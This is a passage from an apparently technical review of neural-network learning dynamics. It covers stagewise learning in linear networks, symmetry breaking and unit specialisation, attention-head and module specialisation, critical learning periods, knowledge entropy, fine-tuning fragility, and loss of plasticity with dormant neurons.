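Learning is slow at first because $a$ is small: each weight's update depends on the other weight, and both are tiny. It speeds up as they grow, and slows down again as the error, $s - a$, disappears. The result is an S-shaped curve:

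$$a(t) = \frac{s \, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value. Setting $a = s/2$ gives the time the network needs to learn half of the mode:

$$t_{half} = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

Starting from 0.001, a mode of strength 3 takes $(\tau/6) \ln 2999$, or about $1.33\tau$. A mode of strength 1 takes $(\tau/2) \ln 999$, or about $3.45\tau$. The network has learned nearly all of the stronger mode before it has learned much of the weaker one:

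| Time | Share learned, strength 3 | Share learned, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1\tau$ | 12% | 0.7% |
| $2\tau$ | 98% | 5% |
| $3\tau$ | Nearly 100% | 29% |
| $4\tau$ | Nearly 100% | 75% |
| $5\tau$ | Nearly 100% | 96% |

A network with only one layer of weights reaches the halfway point of every mode after about $0.69\tau$, regardless of the mode's strength, so it doesn't learn in stages. The two-layer network can represent exactly the same functions, so its stages come from how gradient descent works through two layers.

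### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the modes with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four can grow, the two animals can move, the two plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own. The decomposition gives these modes, with strengths relative to the weakest:

| Mode | Strength | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
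| What all four items share | 2.65 | $1.49\tau$ |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | $2.15\tau$ |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | $3.45\tau$ |
| Oak or rose | 1 | $3.45\tau$ |

The network therefore separates animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon, a pattern called progressive differentiation. Saxe and colleagues found the same order in larger datasets with a tree structure. Networks learn broad distinctions first because these account for more of the data than fine ones.

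Learning in this order causes temporary mistakes. In the four-item example, the mode that all items share and the animal mode each contribute 0.25 to the prediction that a salmon can fly, because the other animal, the canary, can. The canary-or-salmon mode contributes -0.5, but the network learns it last. The prediction therefore rises to about 0.38 at around $2.6\tau$ before falling to zero. A network with one layer of weights never makes this kind of mistake.

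In this example, the effective rank of the hidden layer also falls and then rises, as it does at the start of language-model pretraining. If we exclude the mode that all items share, the other three start at the same tiny size, so the effective rank starts at 3. It falls to about 1.6 as the animal-or-plant mode grows faster than the two finer modes, then rises to about 2.9 as they catch up. The example does not reproduce the later compression phase.

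The network learns the strongest distinctions first, and these aren't always the broadest. Saxe and colleagues show that if mid-level categories such as birds and fish differ sharply enough from each other, their modes become stronger than the mode that separates animals from plants, so the network learns them sooner.

A category can also be too weak to learn. For a category buried in noisy data, Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as

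$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

The category covers $K_o$ of the $N_o$ items and $K_f$ of the $N_f$ properties. Its properties occur with probability $p$ inside the category and $q$ elsewhere. The network learns nothing about the category unless its coherence, $C$, is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and the first factor of $C$ equal to 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of 0.71, so the network can't distinguish it from noise.

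This explains the order in which a network learns, but not why individual neurons specialise. In this analysis, the hidden layer can be rotated without changing the network's predictions, so one neuron could respond only to the difference between animals and plants, or every neuron could carry a little of every mode. For neurons to specialise, something has to make one of these arrangements better than the others.

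### How similar units become different

A nonlinear activation function can lead hidden units to specialise. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) studies a "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network of the same kind. At each step, the student receives a new random input and the teacher's output for it. Each network's output is the sum of its hidden units' activations, and training changes only the student's input weights. Because researchers know the teacher's weights, they can measure specialisation directly, as the overlap between each student unit's weights and each teacher unit's.

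Gradient descent updates the weights of student unit $i$ by

$$\Delta \mathbf{w}_i = \eta \, (y - \hat{y}) \, g'(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}) \, \mathbf{x}$$

where $y$ is the teacher's output, $\hat{y}$ is the student's output and $g'$ is the slope of the activation function. Nothing in this formula depends on $i$ except the unit's own weights. Two units that start with identical weights would therefore receive identical updates for ever. Random starting weights make the units slightly different, and specialisation has to grow from these small differences.

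Suppose the teacher has two units and computes $\tanh(x_1) + \tanh(x_2)$. A student can imitate it fairly well with two identical units that each respond to the average of the inputs, which gives $2\tanh((x_1 + x_2)/2)$:

| Inputs | Teacher | Student with identical units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| 2 and 2 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.96 | 1.52 |

The student's output is almost correct for small inputs, where tanh is close to a straight line, and exactly correct when the inputs are equal. The output is wrong when the inputs are large and different. To correct this, one unit has to respond to $x_1$ and the other to $x_2$.

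Gradient descent finds the shared solution quickly, and the loss then stays almost level for a long time. According to Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Saad and Solla traced this plateau to a point where every student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit. The point is unstable. If one student unit is slightly closer to a particular teacher unit, gradient descent moves it closer still, and the difference between the student units, $\delta$, grows exponentially:

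$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 \, e^{ct} \quad \Rightarrow \quad t_{plateau} \approx \frac{1}{c} \ln \frac{1}{\delta_0}$$

where $c$ is the growth rate and the plateau ends when $\delta$ is around 1. With an initial difference of 0.0001, the plateau lasts twice as long as with a difference of 0.01. For most of that time, the units are moving apart but the difference is still too small to affect the loss much. When it becomes large enough, the loss drops and each student unit settles on one teacher unit.

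Physicists call this symmetry breaking. Swapping the two student units would leave the network's weights unchanged in the shared solution, but not after specialisation. The error that remains in the shared solution makes the units diverge, though which unit takes which job depends on chance.

The same thing happens in other settings. *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* shows that Saad and Solla's equations apply to any number of hidden units and become exact as the number of inputs grows. *The Dynamics of On-line Learning in Radial Basis Function Networks* (Freeman and Saad, 1997) describes symmetric, symmetry-breaking and convergence phases in networks whose units each respond to inputs near a particular point. For networks that reuse a fixed training set instead of seeing new examples, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik calculated in *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee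 machines* that specialised solutions appear abruptly once the training set reaches a critical size.

### Wide networks learn two shared approximations first

Saad and Solla tracked the overlap between every pair of units, which becomes unmanageable in wide networks. Zhou and colleagues instead tracked the distribution of these overlaps for a student and teacher that each have $k$ hidden units, where $k$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$.

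Their analysis splits the activation function into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and higher-order terms:

$$\sigma(z) = \mu_0 + \mu_1 z + \frac{\mu_2}{2}(z^2 - 1) + \frac{\mu_3}{6}(z^3 - 3z) + \dots$$

The network learns the teacher's linear part first. This part depends only on the sum of all the units' weights, so it doesn't matter how the weights are divided between units.

The student network next learns the quadratic part, which constrains the weights further but still doesn't determine what each unit should respond to. For example, two teacher units that respond to $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. Student units that respond to $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$ and $-0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ contribute the same total when squared, although neither matches a teacher unit. Only the higher-order terms penalise such mixtures, so the units can't specialise until these terms take effect.

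By the end of the quadratic stage, the student has learned no more than a method with fixed random features could learn from a similar amount of data. The hidden units are useful as a group, but each still overlaps only weakly with any individual teacher unit.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated how long each stage takes. The table shows roughly how much the number of training steps increases when both the width and the number of inputs double, at a fixed learning rate and ignoring a logarithmic correction:

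| What the network learns | Steps grow in proportion to | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear part | $d$ | 2 times |
| Quadratic part | $d^2$ | 4 times |
| Specialised units, tanh | $k^{2.5}$ | 5.7 times |
| Specialised units, ReLU | $k^3$ | 8 times |

Tanh has no quadratic part, so a tanh network skips that stage. Specialisation takes longer in wide networks because each student unit has to match one teacher unit among many, and training uses only the teacher units' combined output. In simulations with up to 560 hidden units, specialisation began when the theory predicted.

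Learning the shared approximations first also speeds up specialisation. Updates from single examples are noisy, and much of that noise comes from the linear and quadratic parts. Once the student has learned these parts, gradient descent keeps correcting random departures from them, which reduces the noise. For ReLU, Zhou and colleagues calculate that specialisation can therefore happen up to about 75 times sooner. But the calculation assumes the weights never depart from the learned linear and quadratic parts, which is only approximately true.

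A network can also specialise without becoming accurate. ReLU can be written as $z/2 + |z|/2$, and $|z|$ is the same for $z$ and $-z$, so a student unit can match the nonlinear part of a teacher unit while pointing in exactly the opposite direction. The output weights in Zhou and colleagues' networks were fixed, so these units couldn't correct the sign later, and the student got stuck with an imperfect solution. Tanh doesn't have this ambiguity, and its units eventually lined up with the right teacher units.

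### Attention heads that start together and then diverge

Symmetry breaking also occurs in a simple model of attention. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, gave a single attention layer a sequence of tokens in which one token contained a signal and the rest were noise. The layer had to pick out the token with the signal. Each head $h$ has a vector $\mathbf{k}_h$, and it scores a token $\mathbf{x}_\ell$ by how well the two match. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

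$$\text{weight}_{h\ell} = \frac{e^{\mathbf{k}_h \cdot \mathbf{x}_\ell}}{\sum_{\ell'} e^{\mathbf{k}_h \cdot \mathbf{x}_{\ell'}}}$$

The layer's output is the average of what its heads select.

In one version of the task, the signal is $A + B$ in half of the sequences and $A - B$ in the other half, where $A$ and $B$ are two unrelated directions. The average signal is $A$, so a head aligned with $A$ does fairly well on every sequence. All heads first move towards $A$, then diverge, some towards $A + B$ and others towards $A - B$. With two heads and token vectors of 10,000 numbers, the heads aligned with $A$ after about 1 unit of training time but didn't diverge until about 10.

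The delay has the same cause as the plateau in Saad and Solla's networks. In a space of $D$ dimensions, a random vector's overlap with $B$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.01 in this example. The overlap grows exponentially from that small value until the heads differ noticeably, so the delay increases with $\log D$. Going from 10,000 to 100 million dimensions would only double the delay. The proof covers heads with small starting weights and a signal with a small average, but simulations showed the same behaviour outside those limits.

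When the signal contains several features of different strengths, the heads learn them one at a time, starting with the one that varies most, much as the two-layer linear network does. The heads split into two groups for the strongest feature, one for its positive direction and one for its negative direction, and each group splits again for the next feature. With three features, eight heads ended up covering all eight combinations of signs. They had a clear division of labour, although each head responded to a mixture of features rather than to just one.

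The split isn't always even at first, because it depends on the random starting weights. Some heads in the simulations later moved to a different group, which lowered the loss. Heads in the small language model that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues studied also changed function during training.

The kind of specialisation also depends on the attention function, even when the data is the same. Because a head's softmax weights always add up to 1, a head that doesn't recognise the signal still contributes noise. Sagitova and colleagues tried "Bayes-softmax", which divides each head's scores by a total for all heads, so that a head with low scores contributes little. Heads using this function tended to learn single features instead of combinations. When the signal was images of handwritten digits, softmax heads mixed several digits together, while Bayes-softmax produced heads with distinct digit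 patterns.

### When the starting weights decide

In the two-unit example above, a student with identical units could not match the teacher. But if the teacher has only one unit and the student has two, the student can either use one unit and leave the other idle, or have each unit produce half the output. The two solutions can be equally accurate, so reducing the error no longer requires the units to differ.

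Goldt and colleagues had earlier found that spare units specialised in networks with S-shaped activation functions but not in ReLU networks. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed this result by choosing different starting weights, so that a ReLU network specialised and a network with an S-shaped activation function did not.

They explain this as a race between pathways. Take a linear network with two hidden neurons, each with input weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an output weight $h$. The difference between the two layers of a pathway is

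$$\lambda = h^2 - \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2$$

Gradient descent changes $h^2$ and $\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2$ by the same amount when the learning rate is small, so $\lambda$ keeps its starting value throughout training. For suitably scaled inputs, it also helps to determine how fast the pathway learns:

$$\text{speed} = \frac{\sqrt{4s^2 + \lambda^2}}{\tau}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the pattern. With $s = 1$, a balanced pathway ($\lambda = 0$) has a speed of $2/\tau$, the same as in Saxe and colleagues' equation. A pathway with $\lambda = 3$ has a speed of about $3.6/\tau$.

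As the faster pathway learns, it leaves less error for the slower one to correct, so the slower one learns even more slowly. If the faster pathway finishes learning before the slower one has learned much, its neuron does the whole task and the other neuron stays inactive. If the pathways start at similar speeds, the two neurons share the task. Specialisation therefore depends on how much the pathways differ from each other, as well as on how unbalanced each one is.

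Jarvis and colleagues then studied nonlinear networks with two hidden units learning from a one-unit teacher. One of their measures of specialisation is the entropy of the output weights, calculated from each unit's share of the total size. The entropy is highest, at 0.69, when both units have the same output weight, and falls to 0.06 when one unit has 99% of the total. Two other measures use the size of each unit's input weights, alone or combined with its output weight, because a unit can also be idle if its activation is close to zero.

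Specialisation depended most on how unequal the output weights were at the start, for both ReLU and S-shaped activation functions, though the overall size of the weights also mattered. These experiments show that the activation function doesn't determine the outcome by itself. But in the most unequal starting condition, one unit had all of the output weight before training began. Part of the result is therefore that training can preserve a division of labour the researchers set up, which is less surprising than creating one from nearly equal units.

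Jarvis and colleagues ran a more realistic test with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds the images from them. They multiplied the usual starting scale by $g$ in the encoder's earlier layers and by $1/g$ in its last layer, then trained the network on pictures of simple 3D scenes. With smaller values of $g$, individual numbers corresponded more closely to single properties of the scene, while the quality of the rebuilt images hardly changed. This supports the theory's prediction in a deeper network, although only for one design and one set of images.

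### Modules with limited resources

Whole modules can also fail to specialise. Building a network from separate modules doesn't guarantee that each one learns a different part of the task. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* makes this point in a theoretical study of linear modules.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tests this in networks with two modules. Each network receives images of two handwritten digits and must report one of them if both are odd or both are even, and the other if not. In an ideal division of labour, each module recognises one digit and sends the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

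The researchers measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Probing:** they trained a new classifier to identify each digit from one module's activations.
- **Ablation:** they removed one module and measured how much worse a classifier became at identifying each digit.
- **Correlation:** they kept one digit the same, changed the other, and measured how similar the module's activations remained.

Each method gives a score, $M$, for how strongly a module is linked to a digit. They rescaled the scores so that chance level is 0 and the maximum is 1, then calculated

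$$F_m = M_{m,1} - M_{m,2}, \qquad F = \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{2}$$

Suppose a classifier using module 1 identifies the first digit 90% of the time and the second digit 50% of the time. Chance is 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.89 and 0.44, and $F_1$ is 0.44. If module 2 has the opposite preference, the network's specialisation, $F$, is also 0.44. $F$ would be 1 if each module contained perfect information about one digit and none about the other.

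Separate modules turned out not to be enough. Béna and Goodman varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present, and calculated a standard measure of structural modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1 - p}{2(1 + p)}$$

$Q$ ranges from 0 when the modules are fully connected to 0.5 when there are no connections between them. Specialisation was still weak above 0.4, a level the researchers describe as very modular. For modules of 25 neurons, a $Q$ of 0.4 means about 70 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. Specialisation rose sharply only when there were far fewer connections than this. All three measures followed this trend, even though each module received only one of the digits.

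Whether the modules specialised also depended on the data and on the rest of the design:

| Condition | Effect on specialisation |
|---|---|
| The two digits are often the same | Prevents it when the correlation is strong |
| The modules recognise letters from separate sets | Increases it |
| Fewer connections between modules | Increases it, especially if each module sees one digit |
| Fewer neurons per module | Increases it, especially if both modules see both digits |
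| A narrow layer of five neurons before the output | Increases it |
| One output layer for both modules instead of one each | Increases it |

When both modules see both digits, a large module can learn the whole task. If each module is too small to recognise both digits, the error is lower when each recognises a different one. Limited resources therefore create error that similar units can't remove, much as the nonlinear terms do in Saad and Solla's networks.

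The measures don't detect every division of labour. When the modules had separate outputs, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied it with information. The deciding module had to identify both digits, so it scored low on specialisation despite having a clearly different role.

Specialisation also changed over the several time steps the network took to process a single pair of images. The modules became much less specialised as soon as they exchanged information over many connections. If the images were noisy, specialisation kept falling because the modules continued to gain from sharing new information. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialise in it. A trained network's specialisation score can therefore depend on when researchers measure it.

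### Applying the models to large transformers

Most of these models have only one or two trainable layers of weights, and none combines attention heads from different layers, so they can't show how an induction head comes to rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Sagitova and colleagues compare the order in which the heads in their model specialise with the order measured in small language models, which learn common word pairs first and induction later. The similarity suggests a possible cause but doesn't establish it, because the heads in their model all perform the same operation on different features, while an induction circuit has to develop a new operation.

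The data is also much simpler than language. Zhou and colleagues' student network learns from random inputs and a teacher with the same number of units, so each student unit can specialise in matching one teacher unit. Neurons in language models often respond to several features at once, and it is an open question whether symmetry breaking would still give single neurons clear roles there.

The lack of visible plateaus in a large model's loss is only weak evidence that its parts don't specialise suddenly, because overlapping S-shaped curves for many patterns could add up to a smooth decline.

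These theories also mostly use squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas language models train on cross-entropy, usually with weight decay, which can favour compact circuits. However, Zhou and colleagues' network sees each example only once, much as language models do in pretraining.

A language model has no known teacher to compare its units with, and Zhou and colleagues say that finding signs of the same stages without one is a challenge for future work. One possible test is to start a small transformer's heads with more similar weights. If symmetry breaking makes the heads diverge, each hundredfold reduction in their initial differences should delay the divergence by roughly the same number of steps.

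## Does specialisation make a network harder to teach?

Networks often become harder to teach during training, but there is little evidence that specialisation is the main cause. Late checkpoints of a language model can learn less from new text than early ones, and they use their neurons slightly less evenly. But a lower learning rate closes the gap in learning, and some networks keep getting worse at learning without a matching rise in inactive neurons.

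### How evenly a model uses its neurons

A feed-forward layer adds up one stored vector per neuron, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the token. Earlier research suggests that these vectors hold facts, so Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, call them memory vectors. To measure how evenly a layer uses them, they average the size of neuron $i$'s coefficient over all tokens, which gives $\bar{c}_i$, and then calculate

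$$p_i = \frac{\bar{c}_i}{\sum_k \bar{c}_k}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Knowledge entropy is the sum of $H$ over all layers. In a layer with four vectors, $H$ is 1.39 if their shares are equal, and 0.94 if they are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

In OLMo 1B and 7B, knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining. It fell in every layer, and most in the last, but the fall was small. In the 1B model, the total stayed between about 143.3 and 143.9, a range of 0.4%. Averaged over the model's 16 layers, a fall of that size is like losing about 4% of the vectors in a layer that uses them all equally.

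Knowledge entropy can fall even while the activation ratio rises, as it does for similar gated models in the Sparsing Law. The activation ratio counts the neurons used for one token at a time, whereas knowledge entropy averages each neuron's use over all tokens before comparing neurons. Suppose that four tokens each use a different one of four neurons, with equal strength. The activation ratio is 25% and the entropy is 1.39. Later in training, all four tokens use neuron 1 with a strength of 7, and three of them also each use a different one of the other neurons with a strength of 4. The activation ratio has risen to 44%, but the neurons' shares of the total strength are now 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy has fallen to 0.94.

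The example also shows that knowledge entropy doesn't measure specialisation directly. The layer started with four perfect specialists, yet its entropy was the highest possible. A fall in entropy means that some neurons account for a larger share of the layer's activity, whether or not they have become more specialised.

### Teaching invented facts to early and late checkpoints

Uneven use could make learning harder because gradient descent changes each memory vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ in proportion to its coefficient $c_i$:

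$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{v}_i} = c_i \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{f}}$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the layer's output. A vector with a coefficient of 0.7 gets an update seven times as large as one with a coefficient of 0.1. If the same vectors have large coefficients for most text, new facts will keep overwriting what those vectors already store.

To test this, Kim and colleagues continued training OLMo 1B from different checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, and mixed in 130 paragraphs of invented facts. They measured learning as the percentage improvement in the log probability of correct answers about those facts, and forgetting as the percentage drop in the average score on six standard benchmarks. They also repeated the experiment at a quarter of the learning rate:

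| Starting checkpoint | Learning, rate 0.0004 | Forgetting, rate 0.0004 | Learning, rate 0.0001 | Forgetting, rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 118,000 | 25.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| Step 369,000 | 24.8% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 3.2% |
| Step 554,000 | 21.4% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 4.6% |
| Step 738,000 (last) | 18.8% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 7.3% |

At the higher rate, the last checkpoint learned about a quarter less than the earliest one and forgot nearly twice as much. At the lower rate, the last checkpoint learned slightly more than the earliest but still forgot more. Both experiments started from the same checkpoints, with the same knowledge entropy, so uneven use of neurons alone can't make a model learn less.

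Knowledge entropy correlated strongly with learning (0.94) and forgetting (-0.96), but this is weak evidence because all three changed steadily over training. In Pythia 1.4B, which trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo, knowledge entropy fell while the ability to learn new facts improved. Kim and colleagues suggest that this happened because many of Pythia's weights were still close to random.

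Their best evidence that uneven use causes difficulty comes from an experiment in which they changed how evenly the neurons were used. In the last OLMo checkpoint, they rescaled the weights that produce the coefficients for the half of the neurons with the lowest average coefficients. When they raised these coefficients to the layer's average or higher, the model generally learned more and forgot less. When they set them to half the average, it did worse on both.

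The paper shows these gains in charts without giving figures. The altered model recovered only partly and still did worse than mid-training checkpoints with similar knowledge entropy, so something else must also have changed during training. Scaling the weights also changes the layer's output and the size of its updates, so the benefit may not come from more even use.

### When learning more makes a model fragile

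More pretraining can also make a model harder to teach. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoint was better before fine-tuning, but after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of its responses and about 2% lower on science questions. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

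Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so checkpoints from a single run differ in both learning rate and amount of training text. This complicates both comparisons of OLMo checkpoints. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on different amounts of text and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The noise did more damage to models trained on more text, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

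They explain this with the two-layer linear network that Saxe and colleagues analysed, which learns one pattern at a time. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ removes an error of $\sigma^2$. But if the network has $d$ dimensions and the noise has variance $\gamma^2$, the new pattern also gives the noise another way to affect the output, which adds an error of $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. The net change in error is

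$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, learning a pattern of strength 1 lowers the noisy network's error by 0.5, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Because the network learns strong patterns first, training lowers the noisy network's error at first and eventually raises it.

The network has become fragile because it depends on more patterns. This could also explain why late checkpoints in Kim and colleagues' experiment forgot more, and why smaller updates helped.

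### Critical learning periods

The earliest stages of training can also have lasting effects. In animals, a critical period is a stage of early development when a temporary sensory problem causes permanent harm. A kitten that has one eye covered during this period, for example, can permanently lose vision in that eye.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, reproduced this in an image classifier. They trained it on blurred photographs for a varying number of epochs, then on clear ones for another 160. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times higher than normal. In another experiment, 40 epochs of blur did the most damage when they began around epoch 30, and had little or no effect when they began much later. Studies that covered one of a kitten's eyes for 10 to 12 days at different ages found a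 similar rise and fall in sensitivity.

The harm depended on what the network learned from the altered images. Training on upside-down images or shuffled labels had no lasting effect. Pure noise did less damage than blur, although it contained no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on blurred images learns that images have no fine detail, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing about them. They compare training on noise to raising animals in darkness, which can prolong the critical period.

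They also measured how strongly the network's predictions depend on its weights, using the trace of the Fisher information:

$$\text{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $p_w(y|x)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to label $y$ for image $x$. In a network trained only on clear images, this quantity rose rapidly at first, then fell as accuracy levelled off but still improved slightly. Sensitivity to blur closely followed the same curve.

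Achille and colleagues suggest that the network forms strong connections early and then loses the ability to redistribute information between its layers. When the images were blurred for 100 epochs, the network came to rely on its later layers instead of its middle ones, and this shift hardly reversed once the images were clear.

This fits the idea that a network becomes specialised and then inflexible. But the Fisher information of the affected network stayed higher than normal after the blur ended, so a low overall level can't have stopped it from recovering. Blur might also do the most damage early simply because the network learns most of its features then.

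### Competition between pathways

Biologists usually attribute critical periods to chemical changes that make it harder for the brain to form new connections. Artificial networks have no such chemistry. A falling learning rate could have a similar effect, but Achille and colleagues also found critical periods at a constant learning rate.

Depth seems to matter more. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, found critical periods in deep linear networks that combine two sources of input, but not in shallow ones. Their follow-up, *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), traces critical periods to the kind of race between pathways that Jarvis and colleagues described. When the researchers blocked one of two pathways for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every pattern and left no error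 for the blocked pathway to learn from. A block in the middle of training affected only the patterns that the network hadn't yet learned, and a late block had almost no effect.

Pathway B could still learn. In another simulation, the researchers blocked B early and permanently prevented A from representing one pattern. Once the block ended, B learned exactly that pattern. This matches an experiment on animals that had one eye covered and part of the other eye damaged. The covered eye later learned to see only in the area corresponding to the damage.

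In these simulations, the network as a whole learned the task equally well, so competition between pathways doesn't explain why blur raises the final error. A second experiment comes closer to explaining this. The researchers trained networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table with a complex underlying pattern, then of another table with a simpler pattern. With 2,000 known entries, three-layer networks made larger errors on the second table if they had spent too long on the first. This didn't happen when 4,000 entries were known.

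The features from the first table could fit a few entries in the second, so the error was too small to make the network replace them. The harm came from earlier learning combined with scarce data, not from weights that could no longer change. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also distinguishes this kind of competition from a general loss of the ability to learn.

### Loss of plasticity

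That general decline is called loss of plasticity. The network gets worse at learning new things, which is different from forgetting old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks didn't get harder on average, but accuracy fell from as high as 88% on early tasks to about the level of a linear network by the 2,000th. In an earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), accuracy fell from 89% to 77%.

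In a second test, a network learned to recognise 100 classes of image, with five new classes added at a time. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind. By the end, its accuracy was 5% lower. More of its units were active less than 1% of the time, and its activations had become less diverse.

Dohare and colleagues tried several remedies:

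| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Penalises large weights | The two-object classifier kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks |
| Shrink and Perturb | Adds small random changes to the weights as well as the L2 penalty | Worked well on two-object tasks, and reduced the loss in the 100-class test |
| Continual backpropagation | Restarts a small share of little-used units with new random weights | Worked best on two-object tasks, and prevented the loss in the 100-class test |
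| Adam, dropout and normalisation | Standard ways to improve training | Made the loss worse |

L2 regularisation, which keeps weights small but doesn't restart inactive units, was enough in the first test but not in the second, where the standard network already used it. Large weights and inactive units may therefore both make a network harder to teach, to different degrees in different networks.

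### Dormant neurons

Inactive units are especially common in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide a neuron's average absolute activation by the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}|h_k(x)|}$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ for input $x$, and $n$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, for example, it is dormant if it is at most a tenth as active as the layer's average neuron.

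The share of dormant neurons rose steadily in networks that learned to play Atari games. These networks learn partly from their own estimates of future reward, so the targets they are trained to match keep changing. To test whether this was the cause, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier with fixed labels and again with labels that were shuffled during training. The number of dormant neurons fell with fixed labels but rose sharply after each shuffle. Dormancy in these networks therefore seems to come from having to relearn, rather than from becoming expert at one task.

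Deleting the dormant neurons didn't affect the game-playing networks' performance, so they weren't rare specialists that the networks needed. But the networks could still have lost some capacity to learn. The researchers tested this with a method called ReDo, which gives dormant neurons new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero. If only completely inactive neurons are reset, the network's output doesn't change at first, but those neurons can start learning again. Across 17 games, ReDo improved performance more than weight decay or periodically resetting a whole layer. Resetting random neurons or the most active ones made performance collapse.

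This is good evidence that dormant neurons cause some of the difficulty in these networks, but they aren't the whole problem. *DrM* (2023) reports better results on simulated robot tasks from a method that also resets neurons that aren't dormant. The paper suggests that these resets help the robot explore. The method also uses the share of dormant neurons to guide exploration.

Silent neurons don't always make learning harder. Wild and Anderson's ReLU transformer learned just as well with its silent neurons permanently disabled, although it kept training on the same kind of text, so it didn't have to adapt to anything new.

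### Do the internal changes come first?

The most direct test in language models is by Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026). They trained models with 5 to 314 million weights (excluding those that represent individual tokens) on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

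Learning other languages often helped with Vietnamese at first, especially in larger models. Eventually, every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before this decline was approximately

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights. Doubling the model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, which is broadly consistent with the decline in OLMo-1B. That is an extrapolation to more than three times the size of the largest model tested, and the effects were small enough for differences between languages to obscure them.

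The three smallest models that the researchers tested on a constant mixture of all eight languages also became slower to learn Vietnamese, so the decline doesn't require changing tasks. Resetting all of a language model's weights isn't a good remedy. In *FIRE* (2026), this gave worse results than continuing to train the model, even after it had lost plasticity, presumably because the reset also erased what the model had learned.

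Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues then checked whether changes inside the models tracked the decline in learning. In the model with 53 million weights, over 95% of the neurons in one layer became dormant, and in the model with 106 million, nearly 80% did. But the model with 12 million weights lost more plasticity than either, and its share of dormant neurons didn't rise after the fifth cycle, even though its learning kept getting worse.

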